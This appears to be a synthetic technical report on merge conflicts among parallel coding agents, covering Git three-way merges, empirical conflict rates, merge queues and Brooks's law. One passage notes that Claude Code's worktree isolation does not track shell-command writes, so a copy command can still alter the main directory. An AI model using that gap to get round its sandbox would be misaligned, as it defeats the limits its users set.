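# Coordination Failures Among Unsupervised Coding Agents Sharing a Codebase

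## How several coding agents come to edit the same code

A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to read, edit and run code, over many steps, to finish a task that a person has described. Several agents now often work on the same software project at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) found that 79.4% of the agent-written change proposals it collected were open at the same time as another one in the same project. Even if each agent does its own task well, the combined program may fail. Two changes may touch the same lines or repeat the same work, or one may depend on something that the other removed. Human programmers have these coordination failures too, and most of the vocabulary and tools for dealing with them are older than language models.

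### What one agent does

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns its final message. The main product is usually the edited code on the disk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the same kind of cycle. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again (Anthropic, *How Claude Code works*).

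The model works only from the text in its prompt, and its context window limits how long that text can be. A new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier sessions. Two agents on one project therefore have no information about each other's plans unless a file, a message or a person supplies it.

"Unsupervised" here means that no person approves the individual edits. People describe the task and look at the result when the agent has finished or has proposed its changes for inclusion in the project. In August 2026 Anthropic made this way of working the default on several Claude Code plans. In "auto mode", an automated classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Asking the user to approve each action had provided less supervision than it seemed to. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude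 Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed them. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier caught 89%. But an ordinary edit that contradicts another agent's edit is not dangerous in the sense the classifier checks for, so nothing in the design would lead the classifier to block it.

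### Repositories, branches and worktrees

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of changes to them. Most projects use a version control system called Git to manage the repository. A commit is a recorded snapshot of the files, with an author and a message. To make one, a programmer or an agent first stages the changed files, which adds them to a list called the index, and then commits everything in the index. A branch is a named line of commits that lets work continue separately from the main code.

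When a branch is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main code after people or programs have checked them. Much of the checking is automatic. Projects include tests, short programs that run pieces of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A test finds only the faults it was written to detect, so tests can miss faults that arise when two changes interact in a way neither author anticipated.

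A repository normally has one working directory, the folder where people and agents edit the files. A worktree is an additional working directory with its own files and branch, attached to the same history. According to Git's manual, a new worktree shares everything with the repository except a few separate files, including the index and HEAD, which records the directory's current place in the history.

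### The three-way merge

Merging combines two sets of changes that started from the same version of the code. Git's standard method is the three-way merge, which works on the two edited versions and their common ancestor, called the base. The best-known program for three-way merging is diff3, which Randy Smith wrote in 1988. It became popular through the version control systems CVS and Subversion (Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, 2007).

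Take a base version that computes the price of a ticket:

```
def price(age):
    fee = 2
    cost = 10
    if age < 12:
        cost = 5
    return cost + fee
```

An adult pays 12 and a child under 12 pays 7. Agent A's task is to raise the booking fee, so it changes the second line to `fee = 3`. Agent B's task is to extend the child's price to everyone under 16, so it changes the fourth line to `if age < 16:`. Comparing only the two edited versions would show that they differ on two lines, but not which agent changed which line. Git needs the base to determine that. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (Shen and Meng, 2021) explains that where only one version differs from the base, Git keeps that version's line. The merged function therefore takes its second line from A, its fourth from B and the rest from the base. A 14-year-old now pays 8, the child's price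 plus the new fee, as the two tasks together require.

Now suppose that B's task was to cut the fee, and that B wrote `fee = 1`. Both versions now change the same line of the base in different ways, and nothing in the base shows which to prefer. Git writes both lines into the file between conflict markers and leaves the choice to whoever is merging. *Merge-Bench* (2026), a collection of such cases for testing language models, calls each marked passage a hunk and pairs it with the text that a programmer finally committed.

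### Textual, build and semantic conflicts

The clash between `fee = 3` and `fee = 1` is a textual conflict, which means the version control system cannot combine the two changes, usually because they touch the same lines. A textual conflict also arises when one agent edits a file that another deletes, or when both create a file with the same name and different contents. Some are trivial, and Shen and Meng note that Git reports one even when two branches differ only in how they space a line. But Git does report textual conflicts, so somebody has to resolve them before the merge can go through.

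A build conflict consists of two changes that merge as text but no longer compile, or no longer pass static checks (automatic examination of the code without running it), when they are together. Suppose agent A makes the price depend on the day of the week, while agent B adds group bookings in another file:

```
def price(age, day):         # agent A
total = 20 * price(34)       # agent B
```

B's line supplies one value to a function that now requires two. In a language such as Java, the compiler would reject the combined code. Python would accept it, and the error would appear only when a static checker examined the code or somebody made a group booking. This is typical of what Shen and Meng call "compiling" conflicts. In 93 of the 100 they collected from open-source projects, one branch had added a reference to something that the other had updated, removed or replaced.

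In a semantic conflict the two changes merge and build, and the program behaves wrongly. Suppose customers are paying 1 too little, and two agents each set out to correct it:

```
    fee = 3                  # agent A
    return cost + fee + 1    # agent B
```

Either change alone corrects the adult price to 13. The changed lines are far enough apart that Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the merged function gives a price of 14. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) contains the same pattern, in which two versions each add 1 to a variable and the merge adds 2. It proposes a stricter criterion than the absence of overlapping text: for every input, if one version changed the result, the merged program must give that version's result, and if neither did, it must give the old one. The merged function fails this criterion because it gives 14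 where both versions give 13.

However, the criterion is too strict for many ordinary merges. In the successful example above, a 14-year-old paid 12 in the base, 13 in A's version and 7 in B's. No merged program could match both A and B, but the right answer was 8. Whether two changes conflict in their behaviour depends on what people asked for, so it can't be determined by comparing the programs alone. A more useful measure for agents is joint success, which means that the combined code meets the requirements of every assigned task.

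Tests can partly stand in for those requirements. If a test checks that an adult pays 13, it passes in each agent's branch and fails after the merge. Shen and Meng looked for semantic conflicts, which they call "dynamic" conflicts, by finding merges in which both branches passed their tests and the combined program did not. This works only if somebody reruns the tests on the combined code and the tests cover the behaviour that broke. If one agent caches a result and the other makes a change that leaves it out of date, the existing tests may all still pass.

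### How people arrange the agents

The simplest arrangement puts all the agents in one working directory. OpenAI's Codex app lets users choose, for each task, between "Local", which edits the project's folder directly, and "Worktree". Claude Code has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which several sessions share one directory. A lead session creates and assigns tasks, and the others work through a shared task list and message each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that two sessions that edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each its own set of files.

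With separate worktrees, each agent edits its own copy of the code on its own branch, and the branches are merged afterwards. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a Claude Code command that has the agent split a large change among 5 to 30 other agents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request.

In a hand-off, agent B starts from agent A's finished code, so there are no parallel branches to merge, and B can read the new definition of `price` before calling it. The work takes longer because B has to wait, and B can still misread A's work or undo part of it.

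An orchestrator is an agent or a program that divides the work, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Agents that another agent starts in this way are called subagents. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes an orchestrator called the manager, which first draws up a graph of which units of work depend on which. A unit becomes available only when every unit it depends on is finished and merged into the main code. "Engineer" agents work on available units in parallel, each in its own worktree, and test their work before committing it. The manager then merges the commit. If there is a textual conflict, the engineer whose commit caused it fetches the latest main code and resolves the conflict.

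Often the user coordinates the agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of 14 people who run agents in parallel, found that 11 of them divided code and tasks so that the agents would not touch each other's output. One used worktrees and branches to keep sessions separate. Another set no boundaries and resolved the merge conflicts later.

In all these arrangements the agents usually serve one person's or one team's goal. If two changes clash, someone can say what the booking fee should be, and the orchestrator's instructions may already specify it. Agents may also serve different people, such as two colleagues with an agent each or strangers contributing to the same open-source project. Then `fee = 3` and `fee = 1` may both be what somebody wanted, and dividing the work better will not resolve the disagreement. Communication is also harder. Claude Code lets a user's own sessions message one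 another, wherever they run, but they can't use that channel to message a colleague's sessions, so the two colleagues' agents may share only the repository.

### What goes wrong in one directory, and what worktrees leave unsolved

Agents that share a directory can overwrite each other's work, and because they also share one Git index, they can commit each other's files. If one agent stages a file and another stages a second file before the first commits, the next commit includes both. Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, tested this with two scripted writers in one directory. Each repeatedly created a file in its own folder, staged it and committed it. With a pause of 200 milliseconds between staging and committing, the writers made 333 commits in 400 attempts, and all 333 contained the other writer's file. Most of the remaining attempts in such a run fail because the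 file has already gone into the other writer's commit. Without the pause, 19 of 382 commits contained the other writer's file. In a longer run of 2,000 attempts, also without a pause, four files ended up in no commit. When each writer had its own worktree, every attempt succeeded and no commit contained the wrong file.

The scripts show how the fault arises, but they are weak evidence of how often real agents run into it, because agents commit far less often. But an agent that stages in one step and commits in the next has to wait for the model to run in between, which will usually take longer than 200 milliseconds. The fault also occurred even though the scripts never touched each other's folders, so giving each agent its own files helps prevent overwriting but does not protect the commits.

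Geng and Neubig used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to compare a team of agents sharing one directory with a team whose agents worked in separate worktrees. In the shared directory, the manager assigned the engineers files that did not overlap and warned them not to interfere with each other. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries from a skeleton, a single agent scored 53.1%, the team in a shared directory 56.1% and the team with worktrees 59.1%. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers in code, the team in a shared directory scored 55.5%, below the single agent's 57.2%, while the team with worktrees scored 63.3%. The libraries came with a file structure that suggested how to divide the work. For the papers, the manager had to devise its own division, and instructions alone did not stop the agents from interfering with each other.

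Claude Code blocks a worktree session from editing files in the main directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, its checks do not track which files a shell command writes, so a simple copy command can still change files there.

A larger limitation is that worktrees only postpone the merge. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* says they let several agents work on one repository "without conflicts", which is true while the agents are editing. The clash over the fee, the call with a missing value and the double correction would all still occur between agents in separate worktrees, because they come from the content of the changes. *Claim Plane* (2026) makes the same objection, that worktrees "isolate bytes" and do not establish that two planned changes are compatible. The incompatibility may appear only after an agent has done most of its work.

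Isolation also removes a source of information. Claude Code adds a note to the prompt when a file the agent has read changes on disk. In a shared directory, agent B would get this note after agent A rewrote `price`. If B has its own worktree, its copy of the file doesn't change, so B gets no note and keeps writing `price(34)`.

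## How often human developers' parallel edits conflict

Human programmers have edited separate copies of shared code for decades, and like agents, they cannot see a colleague's change until the colleague shares it. Git records the versions that went into each merge, so researchers can replay old merges and count the failures. In most of the projects studied, roughly 8% to 25% of merges produced a textual conflict. Other merges had no textual conflict but produced code that failed to build or failed its tests.

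### Parallel changes in a telephone switch

In 2001 Dewayne Perry, Harvey Siy and Lawrence Votta published a study of one subsystem of 5ESS, a telephone switching system made by Lucent Technologies. Shao, Khurshid and Perry (2006) restate its main figures in *Mining Change and Version Management Histories to Evaluate an Analysis Tool*. The study's records cover fifteen years, during which the number of developers ranged from 50 to 200. For each edit to a file, Lucent's tools stored the date, the developer and the modification request it served.

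For 12.5% of all edits, a different developer had changed the same file within a day. Of the edits made that close together, 3% physically overlapped. The 3% isn't comparable with a merge conflict rate, because it is a share of single edits, while a merge may combine dozens. Lucent's version control system also had developers change a file in turn, so an overlap meant that one person had altered lines a colleague had just written.

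For each file, the researchers also counted the largest number of modification requests in progress on one day. The highest count was 16. Files with high counts had more faults, even after allowing for each file's age, size and number of edits (p < .0001). Shao and colleagues call parallel changes a "significant cause" of faults, but the correlation doesn't establish cause, because the files that many people need to change at once may also be the hardest to get right.

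### Replaying the merges of open-source projects

Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, examined 3,562 merges from nine open-source projects. Git reported a textual conflict in 564 of them, or 16%. The rate ranged from 7% in jQuery, which had only 15 merges, to 42% in the game server MaNGOS.

The researchers also built and tested the merged code in the three projects whose test suites they could run. Of 1,694 merges, 266 had textual conflicts, 24 failed to build and 109 failed their tests. Git therefore missed a third of the 399 conflicts. The paper misstates this result by giving 33% as the failure rate of "399 merges" that Git reported as clean, and later work has repeated the error. Git actually reported 1,428 merges as clean, of which 133 (9%) failed to build or failed their tests.

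One of the failures came from Voldemort, a distributed storage system. In October 2009, a developer merged two branches that differed by 63,413 lines. Nobody had edited one of the branches for 48 days. Git reported no conflict, but a test that had passed on both branches failed on the merged program because the merge had invalidated a metadata file.

Kasi and Sarma (2013), in *Cassandra*, used a similar method on four projects and found many more hidden failures. Git reported textual conflicts in 154 of their 1,158 merges, and a further 333 failed to build or failed their tests. That is a third of the merges that were clean as text. Two projects appear in both studies:

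| Study | Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Build failures | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brun and colleagues | Git | 1,362 | 17% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Brun and colleagues | Perl | 185 | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| Brun and colleagues | Voldemort | 147 | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Kasi and Sarma | Perl | 185 | 8% | 2% | 30% |
| Kasi and Sarma | Storm | 88 | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| Kasi and Sarma | Jenkins | 505 | 13% | 15% | 6% |
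| Kasi and Sarma | Voldemort | 380 | 14% | 4% | 35% |

The results for Perl nearly agree, but the share of Voldemort merges with test failures is 3% in one study and 35% in the other. The gap may come from the periods studied, since Brun and colleagues stopped in February 2010 and Kasi and Sarma continued to June 2012, or from the way conflicts were counted. Both studies count a merge as a test conflict if the merged program fails its tests, even if the tests were already failing on one of the branches. A test that stayed broken for weeks could therefore make every merge in that time count as a conflict. The 9% figure comes mostly from Git's own repository, where test failures were rare, so neither total is a good estimate for an unfamiliar project.

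Two larger studies count only the conflicts that Git reports. *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports textual conflicts in 19.3% of 36,122 replayed merges from 143 Java projects. The study excluded projects with no conflicts, which raises the rate somewhat. Ghiotto, Murta, Barros and van der Hoek (2020) studied 2,731 Java projects, and in the five they examined closely, between 8% and 21% of merges failed. Xu and colleagues measured conflict rates of 19.8% for pairs of pull requests from the same coding agent and 41.7% for pairs from different agents.

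All these rates depend partly on Git's rules. Git treats edits to two adjacent lines as a conflict even if the edits are unrelated, as *An Analysis of Merge Conflicts and Resolutions in Git-based Open Source Projects* (2018) discusses. Brun and colleagues cite rates of 23% to 47% for four projects that used CVS, an older tool, and suggest that better merging algorithms explain the drop since then.

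### Conflicts and later bugs

Brindescu and colleagues also followed the lines involved in conflicts through later versions to see whether developers had to fix bugs in them. Code associated with a conflict was twice as likely to have a bug as other code. The researchers classified 606 conflicts by hand, and in about 60% the two changes were entangled in the program's logic. They call these conflicts "semantic", but Git reports all of them, so they are textual conflicts as this report uses the term. Code from these conflicts was 26 times as likely to have a bug as code from the other conflicts.

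Resolving a conflict could plausibly introduce bugs, because whoever merges may understand only one of the two changes, and the combined code may skip the review that each change went through. But the 26-fold ratio doesn't isolate that effect. The comparison group includes formatting conflicts, which would rarely cause a bug no matter who resolved them, and complicated logic is prone to bugs even without a merge.

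### A formal definition of interference

Tests can miss a conflict. In *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (1989), Susan Horwitz, Jan Prins and Thomas Reps defined interference without using tests. They wanted an algorithm that would merge two versions only if the result was guaranteed to preserve each version's changes in behaviour and the behaviour that neither changed. Because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, they used a stricter condition that a computer can check from the structure of the code.

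The condition relies on slices. The slice of a statement is the set of statements that can affect it, either by computing a value it uses or by deciding whether it runs. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It compares the slice of each statement in version A with its slice in the base. If the two differ, A has affected that statement. It does the same for version B.
2. It builds a merged program from the slices of everything A affected, everything B affected and everything neither affected.
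3. It checks that every statement A affected has the same slice in the merged program as in A, and makes the same check for B. If any slice differs, the versions interfere and the algorithm rejects the merge.

In the double correction to the ticket price, agent A wrote `fee = 3` and agent B wrote `return cost + fee + 1`. Both changes affect the return statement. Its slice in A's version contains the new fee without the added 1, while its slice in the merged program contains both, so the algorithm correctly reports interference.

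Like the criterion that compares results for every input, this criterion would reject the harmless merge of the higher fee with the extended child's price, because the return statement depends on both changes in the merged program but not in either version. If B had changed something that doesn't affect the price, such as a seat label, this criterion would accept the merge.

In a 2006 paper, Shao and colleagues describe a tool that applies a similar idea to 5ESS. It lists which statements use a variable that another statement sets, before and after each edit. It then follows the changed links forward to find the code they can affect, and compares the results for two edits. The researchers planned to measure how many of the tool's alarms correspond to real faults by checking them against faults that Lucent had later recorded, but the paper includes no results from this check.

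A cruder version of the idea already works fairly well. In *Analyzing Conflict Predictors in Open-Source*, Accioly, Borba and colleagues (2018) tested two warning signs on 5,647 merges from 45 Java projects. One was that both sides had edited the same method, and the other was that one side had edited a method that directly depends on a method the other side had edited. Checking for either sign caught 83% of the conflicts, and 58% of the merges it flagged did conflict.

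### What raises the conflict rate

Shared code and dependencies are therefore useful predictors of conflicts. The size of changes seems to be a weaker predictor than most programmers would expect. *Indicators for Merge Conflicts in the Wild* drew seven likely indicators from a survey of 41 developers, including the number and size of the commits in each branch, and tested them on 32,579 merges from 155 projects. None predicted the number of conflicts well.

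Time apart does seem to matter, at least for a given pair of branches. In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013), which extends the 2011 study, 20% of the pairs that could have merged cleanly later conflicted. Of the textual conflicts, 93% developed from a state in which both developers had committed changes that would still have merged.

The two findings are compatible. Each further edit gives a pair of branches another chance to conflict, so waiting can't make a pair that merges cleanly any safer. But conflicts also depend on where the edits fall, which a commit count doesn't show. A large change to one part of a program may touch nothing that anyone else is using, while two one-line edits can conflict.

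The number of people active at once probably also matters. Kasi and Sarma found that conflicts came in bursts when a lot of work was happening in parallel. They also found that the mix of conflict types, and how long each type took to resolve, varied between projects. The median test failure lasted 14 days in Perl and 2 in Jenkins, while the median textual conflict lasted 10 days in Perl and 4 in Jenkins. These durations overstate the effort because they include any unrelated work that developers did before the fix.

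Estimates of how long conflicts last have also changed. In 2011, Brun and colleagues estimated that textual conflicts lasted 9.8 days on average, with a median of 1.6 days. In 2013, they traced each conflict back from the eventual merge and got an average of 3.2 days and a median of 0.7. Most conflicts are short, but one in MaNGOS lasted 334 days.

### Early warning

Some tools warn programmers while they are still typing, either by showing who is editing which file or by raising an alarm when two people edit pieces of code that depend on each other. Dewan and Hegde (2007), in *Semi-Synchronous Conflict Detection and Resolution in Asynchronous Software Development*, report that their version caught conflicts during editing that would have taken a lot of work to manage later. These tools can raise false alarms, because two people can work in the same file without affecting each other, and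 some edits are experiments that nobody intends to share.

Crystal, the tool that Brun and colleagues built, checks for new commits every ten minutes by default. When it finds some, it merges the developers' work in a background copy, builds the result and runs the tests. It then shows each developer whether a merge with each colleague would succeed and, if not, whose change is responsible. Crystal detects actual conflicts rather than predicting them, but by the time it warns the developers, both have already written their code. It may be more useful when it shows that a merge is still clean, because the developers can then merge before a conflict develops.

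The evidence for Crystal comes from replayed histories, from which Brun and colleagues calculated that 19% of the merges developers could have made earlier would have produced a textual conflict. This shows how often Crystal would have had a conflict to report, but not how developers would have responded. Developers who are warned still have to resolve the conflict, and Kasi and Sarma mention that in earlier work, users of their own awareness tool consistently took longer than a control group without it.

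Cassandra, their alternative, tries to schedule tasks so that developers don't work on conflicting ones at the same time. Developers list the files they expect to edit for each task, and the program works out which other files depend on those. It treats two tasks as conflicting if both edit the same file, or if one edits a file that the other's files depend on. For the busiest six months of their Jenkins data, Cassandra found an order that avoided 81 of 83 conflicts. The researchers could not check this by integrating the changes in the new order, because the changes built on one another. In a simulation with far more conflicts, Cassandra avoided at most 96 of 235, because reordering helps less when most tasks overlap.

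### Merge queues

A merge queue tests each approved change on top of the main code plus every change ahead of it in the queue, and merges only those that pass. Without one, two pull requests can each pass their tests against Monday's main code and still break it once both merge on Tuesday.

If the tests take 30 minutes, a queue that tests one change at a time can admit at most 48 changes a day. A faster queue tests several combinations at once: change A alone, A with B, and A with B and C. If all three pass, all three changes can go in after 30 minutes. If A fails, the other two results are useless because they included A, and the queue has to test B and C again without it. To prepare for every possible outcome, the queue would need one build for the first change, two for the second, four for the third and so on, which adds up to 2ⁿ − 1 builds for n changes, or 1,023 for ten.

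SubmitQueue, which Uber's engineers described in 2019, reduces this number by predicting which changes are likely to pass and running the builds most likely to be needed. It also identifies changes that affect separate parts of the program, so that they don't have to wait for each other. Like any merge queue, it can only catch what the build and the tests catch, and it sends a rejected change back to its author after the work has been done.

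### Three predictions for coding agents

**Conflicts should rise with the number of concurrent changes and with the time they stay unmerged.** Five changes form 10 pairs, and ten changes form 45. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict would be 40% with five changes and 90% with ten. Real conflicts cluster in popular files, so actual rates would not match these exactly. For agents, it probably makes more sense to measure the time unmerged by the number of changes others make than in days, because an agent that finishes in twenty minutes may still be working from code that several others have since altered. Commit counts have predicted conflicts poorly, however, which suggests that many agents might rarely conflict if they work on independent parts of a program.

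**Many clean merges of agents' work will probably still fail.** In the study by Brun and colleagues, 9% of textually clean merges failed, and in the study by Kasi and Sarma, a third did. These figures include only the failures that existing tests could detect. Counting every clean merge as a success would therefore overestimate how well a team of agents has done. The overestimate could be larger if each agent writes tests only for its own change, because no test would then cover the combination.

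**Warnings should help only if they arrive before the edit.** This has the least direct support of the three, since the studies of Crystal and Cassandra mostly replay old projects. There would be less time to warn agents than people, as a check that runs every ten minutes may come after an agent has finished. But an agent can redo an edit quickly and has no other work to get back to, so a late warning might disrupt it much less than it would a programmer. Experiments that compare warnings with advance planning can test this.

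## What team size and communication do to human software projects

Conflicts are only one problem with having many people change a program at once. The people also have to learn the project, wait for one another's work and keep each other informed, and the time this takes can cancel out what an extra worker contributes. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, made the best-known argument to this effect in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a maxim now known as Brooks's law.

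### Brooks's argument

Managers of the time estimated work in man-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks gave three reasons why this doesn't work.

New workers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work, and somebody who already knows these things has to stop and teach them. The book's *Notes and References* include an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can absorb 30% more staff a year. F. J. Corbató of MIT warned that a long project should expect 20% turnover a year, so it has to keep training people even if it doesn't grow.

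Some tasks also cannot be divided among workers, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Brooks compared such tasks to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

Finally, workers have to communicate. If each must coordinate with every other, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four workers form 6 pairs, eight form 28 and sixteen form 120.

Brooks illustrated the law with a small project. Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two carry on, which leaves seven person-months for five people. On these numbers alone, the enlarged team would finish after about 4.4 months and the original team after 5, so the newcomers still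 help. But redividing the work among five people also wastes some of what the three had finished and lengthens the testing. Brooks's conclusion that the newcomers delay the project holds only if this adds more than three person-months of work.

Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It is also narrower than the claim most later researchers tested, that people in larger teams each produce less. A project could lose time when newcomers arrive and still produce more every month once they settle in.

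### A simple model

*Brooks's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, reduces the argument to two growth rates. The gain from dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of workers, while the effort of coordinating and merging it grows with the square of that number. If each worker adds 1 unit of output and each pair of workers reduces output by 0.1, the total output of n workers is n − 0.1 × n(n − 1)/2.

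| Workers | Pairs | Total output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 28 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 55 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 120 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

If each worker adds 1 unit of output and each pair of workers loses 0.1 units to communication, the tenth worker adds a net 0.1 units, the eleventh adds nothing and the twelfth lowers the total. Output per worker, however, starts to fall with the second worker. A team may therefore not be too large even if its members each produce less than people in smaller teams.

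The best team size depends on how much output each pair is assumed to lose to communication. If each pair loses 0.05 units, the best team has 20 or 21 workers and produces 10.5 units. Output also depends on who has to talk to whom. If sixteen workers form four teams of four, and one member of each team deals with the other teams, there are 30 pairs instead of 120. At a loss of 0.1 units per pair, the workers then produce 13 units instead of 4.

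### Do larger teams produce less per person?

Two research groups took this question to the public histories of open-source projects and came back with opposite answers.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, divided the histories of 164 projects into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers in each window with the number of commits. On average, output grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers went with about 2.5 times the output. The researchers suggested that developers might prompt each other to do more, as when one person's commit leads a colleague to fix a bug in it, or that a few exceptional people might do most of the work. In the second case, a larger group is more likely to include one of these people, so output can grow faster than headcount even if developers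 don't help each other.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 popular projects and found that larger teams produced less per member. They counted as a team everyone who had committed in the past 295 days, and measured output by the number of characters changed each week. Total output grew only as team size to the power 0.14, so a team twice as large changed about 10% more code in total, but 45% less per member. When they divided the output only among the people active that week, the fall was 22%. They also objected to measuring output by counting commits, because people in larger teams tend to split their work into smaller ones.

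In their reply, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, argued that the projects were too different to compare. In their own data, the extra output per person disappeared above roughly 30 to 50 active developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had chosen only projects with at least 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to both sets of projects. They counted the projects in which output grew faster than the team:

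| Method | Projects chosen by Sornette and colleagues | Projects chosen by Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The answer depended much more on the method than on the projects. Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to a statistical filter used by Sornette and colleagues, which dropped periods when output hardly varied with team size. Another part came from code that developers had written before publishing a project and then imported in its first months. Teams were small then, so the imports made small teams look productive. Without the first 330 days, the method of Scholtes and colleagues gave 65 projects in the left-hand column whose output grew faster than the team, instead of 29. But with both corrections and all the projects pooled, about half of the original disagreement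 remained.

Much of the rest may come from how each group counted the team, which Gut and Goldman did not vary. In a five-day window, the number of active developers depends on how much work is under way. A release deadline increases both active developers and commits, which would look like rising productivity even if an extra person made no difference. A 295-day window has the opposite bias. It includes people who have already left, which makes projects with many casual contributors look unproductive.

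The most careful estimate comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the 2016 paper. It sampled 201 projects across the full range of team sizes, from 2 developers to 1,711, and used eight measures of output. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the team size was associated with 22% to 30% less output per member, so total output was still 40% to 56% higher. Two of the eight measures suggested a best team size, one of 7 people and the other of 19, but these peaks disappeared after the study controlled for how the members worked together. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on ten projects, using four different programs to extract data from repositories, and found a negative relation between team size and output per member with all four.

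Gote and colleagues also explain how a study could mistakenly find a positive relation between team size and productivity. Among small teams, people in the larger ones edit the code of more colleagues, and developers who do that tend to be more productive. A sample of mostly small projects could therefore show a positive relation even if productivity falls with team size among teams whose members collaborate equally widely.

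The evidence for diminishing returns is fairly good, but the evidence that extra people reduce a team's total output is weak. None of these studies tested Brooks's law itself, because none followed late projects that added staff. They also measured how much code people changed but not its quality.

### Dividing the program so that people need to talk less

If large teams lose time to communication, it should help to divide the program so that most people rarely need to consult each other. David Parnas explained how to do this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a program that builds an index by rotating each line of text, so that every word comes first once, and then sorting the results. The obvious division follows the steps of the computation, with one module to read the lines, another to rotate them and another to sort them. But all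 these modules rely on how the lines are laid out in memory, so a programmer who changes the layout has to change nearly all of them. Parnas instead built each module around a decision that was likely to change. One module stores the lines, and the others get words from it only through a few agreed functions, so a new layout affects only that module.

The programmers still have to agree on those functions. In the ticket-price example, agent A changed an agreed function, `price`, by adding a second parameter, which broke agent B's group bookings. Modules make coordination less frequent by confining it to these interfaces, but a change to an interface can still affect everyone who uses it.

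Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that the design of a system copies the communication structure of the organisation that produces it. Two parts can work together only if their designers have agreed on an interface, so if the designers don't talk, the parts are likely to fit badly. Conway described an organisation that assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that whoever divides up the staff has already made some of the design decisions, perhaps without noticing.

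James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus (2003) studied the effects of difficult communication at Lucent, where modification requests involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar single-site requests. Distance seemed to cause the delay mostly by increasing the number of people involved, because requests with more people took longer. The effect on quality is less clear. Christian Bird and colleagues (2009) found little difference in failures between the parts of Windows Vista built at one site and those built across several.

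Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues (2006) worked out which people in a project need to talk. They combined records of who had edited which files and which files developers tended to change together. If A works on ticket prices, B works on group bookings, and past requests often changed both, then A and B need to coordinate. The researchers then checked which of these pairs had communicated, and called the proportion that had socio-technical congruence. If ten pairs need to coordinate and six do, the congruence is 0.6. In a 2008 follow-up study, developers completed requests faster when congruence was higher. Brooks's n(n − 1)/2 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of pairs that need to coordinate. A team of sixteen could manage well with few conversations if those conversations are between people whose work is connected.

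### Code ownership

Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili (2008) looked for the same connection between organisation and code in the failures of Microsoft's Windows Vista. For each of more than 3,400 components, they calculated eight measures of the people who had worked on it. These included the number of engineers who had edited the component, the number of those who had since left, and how high in the company one had to go to find a manager whose staff had made most of the edits. A statistical model using only these measures identified failure-prone components with 86% precision (the share of flagged components that were failure-prone) and 84% recall (the share of failure-prone components that were flagged). A model based on how much the code had changed reached 79% and 80%. These results don't show that a reorganisation would have prevented the failures, because a component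 that many departments need to edit may simply be central and difficult.

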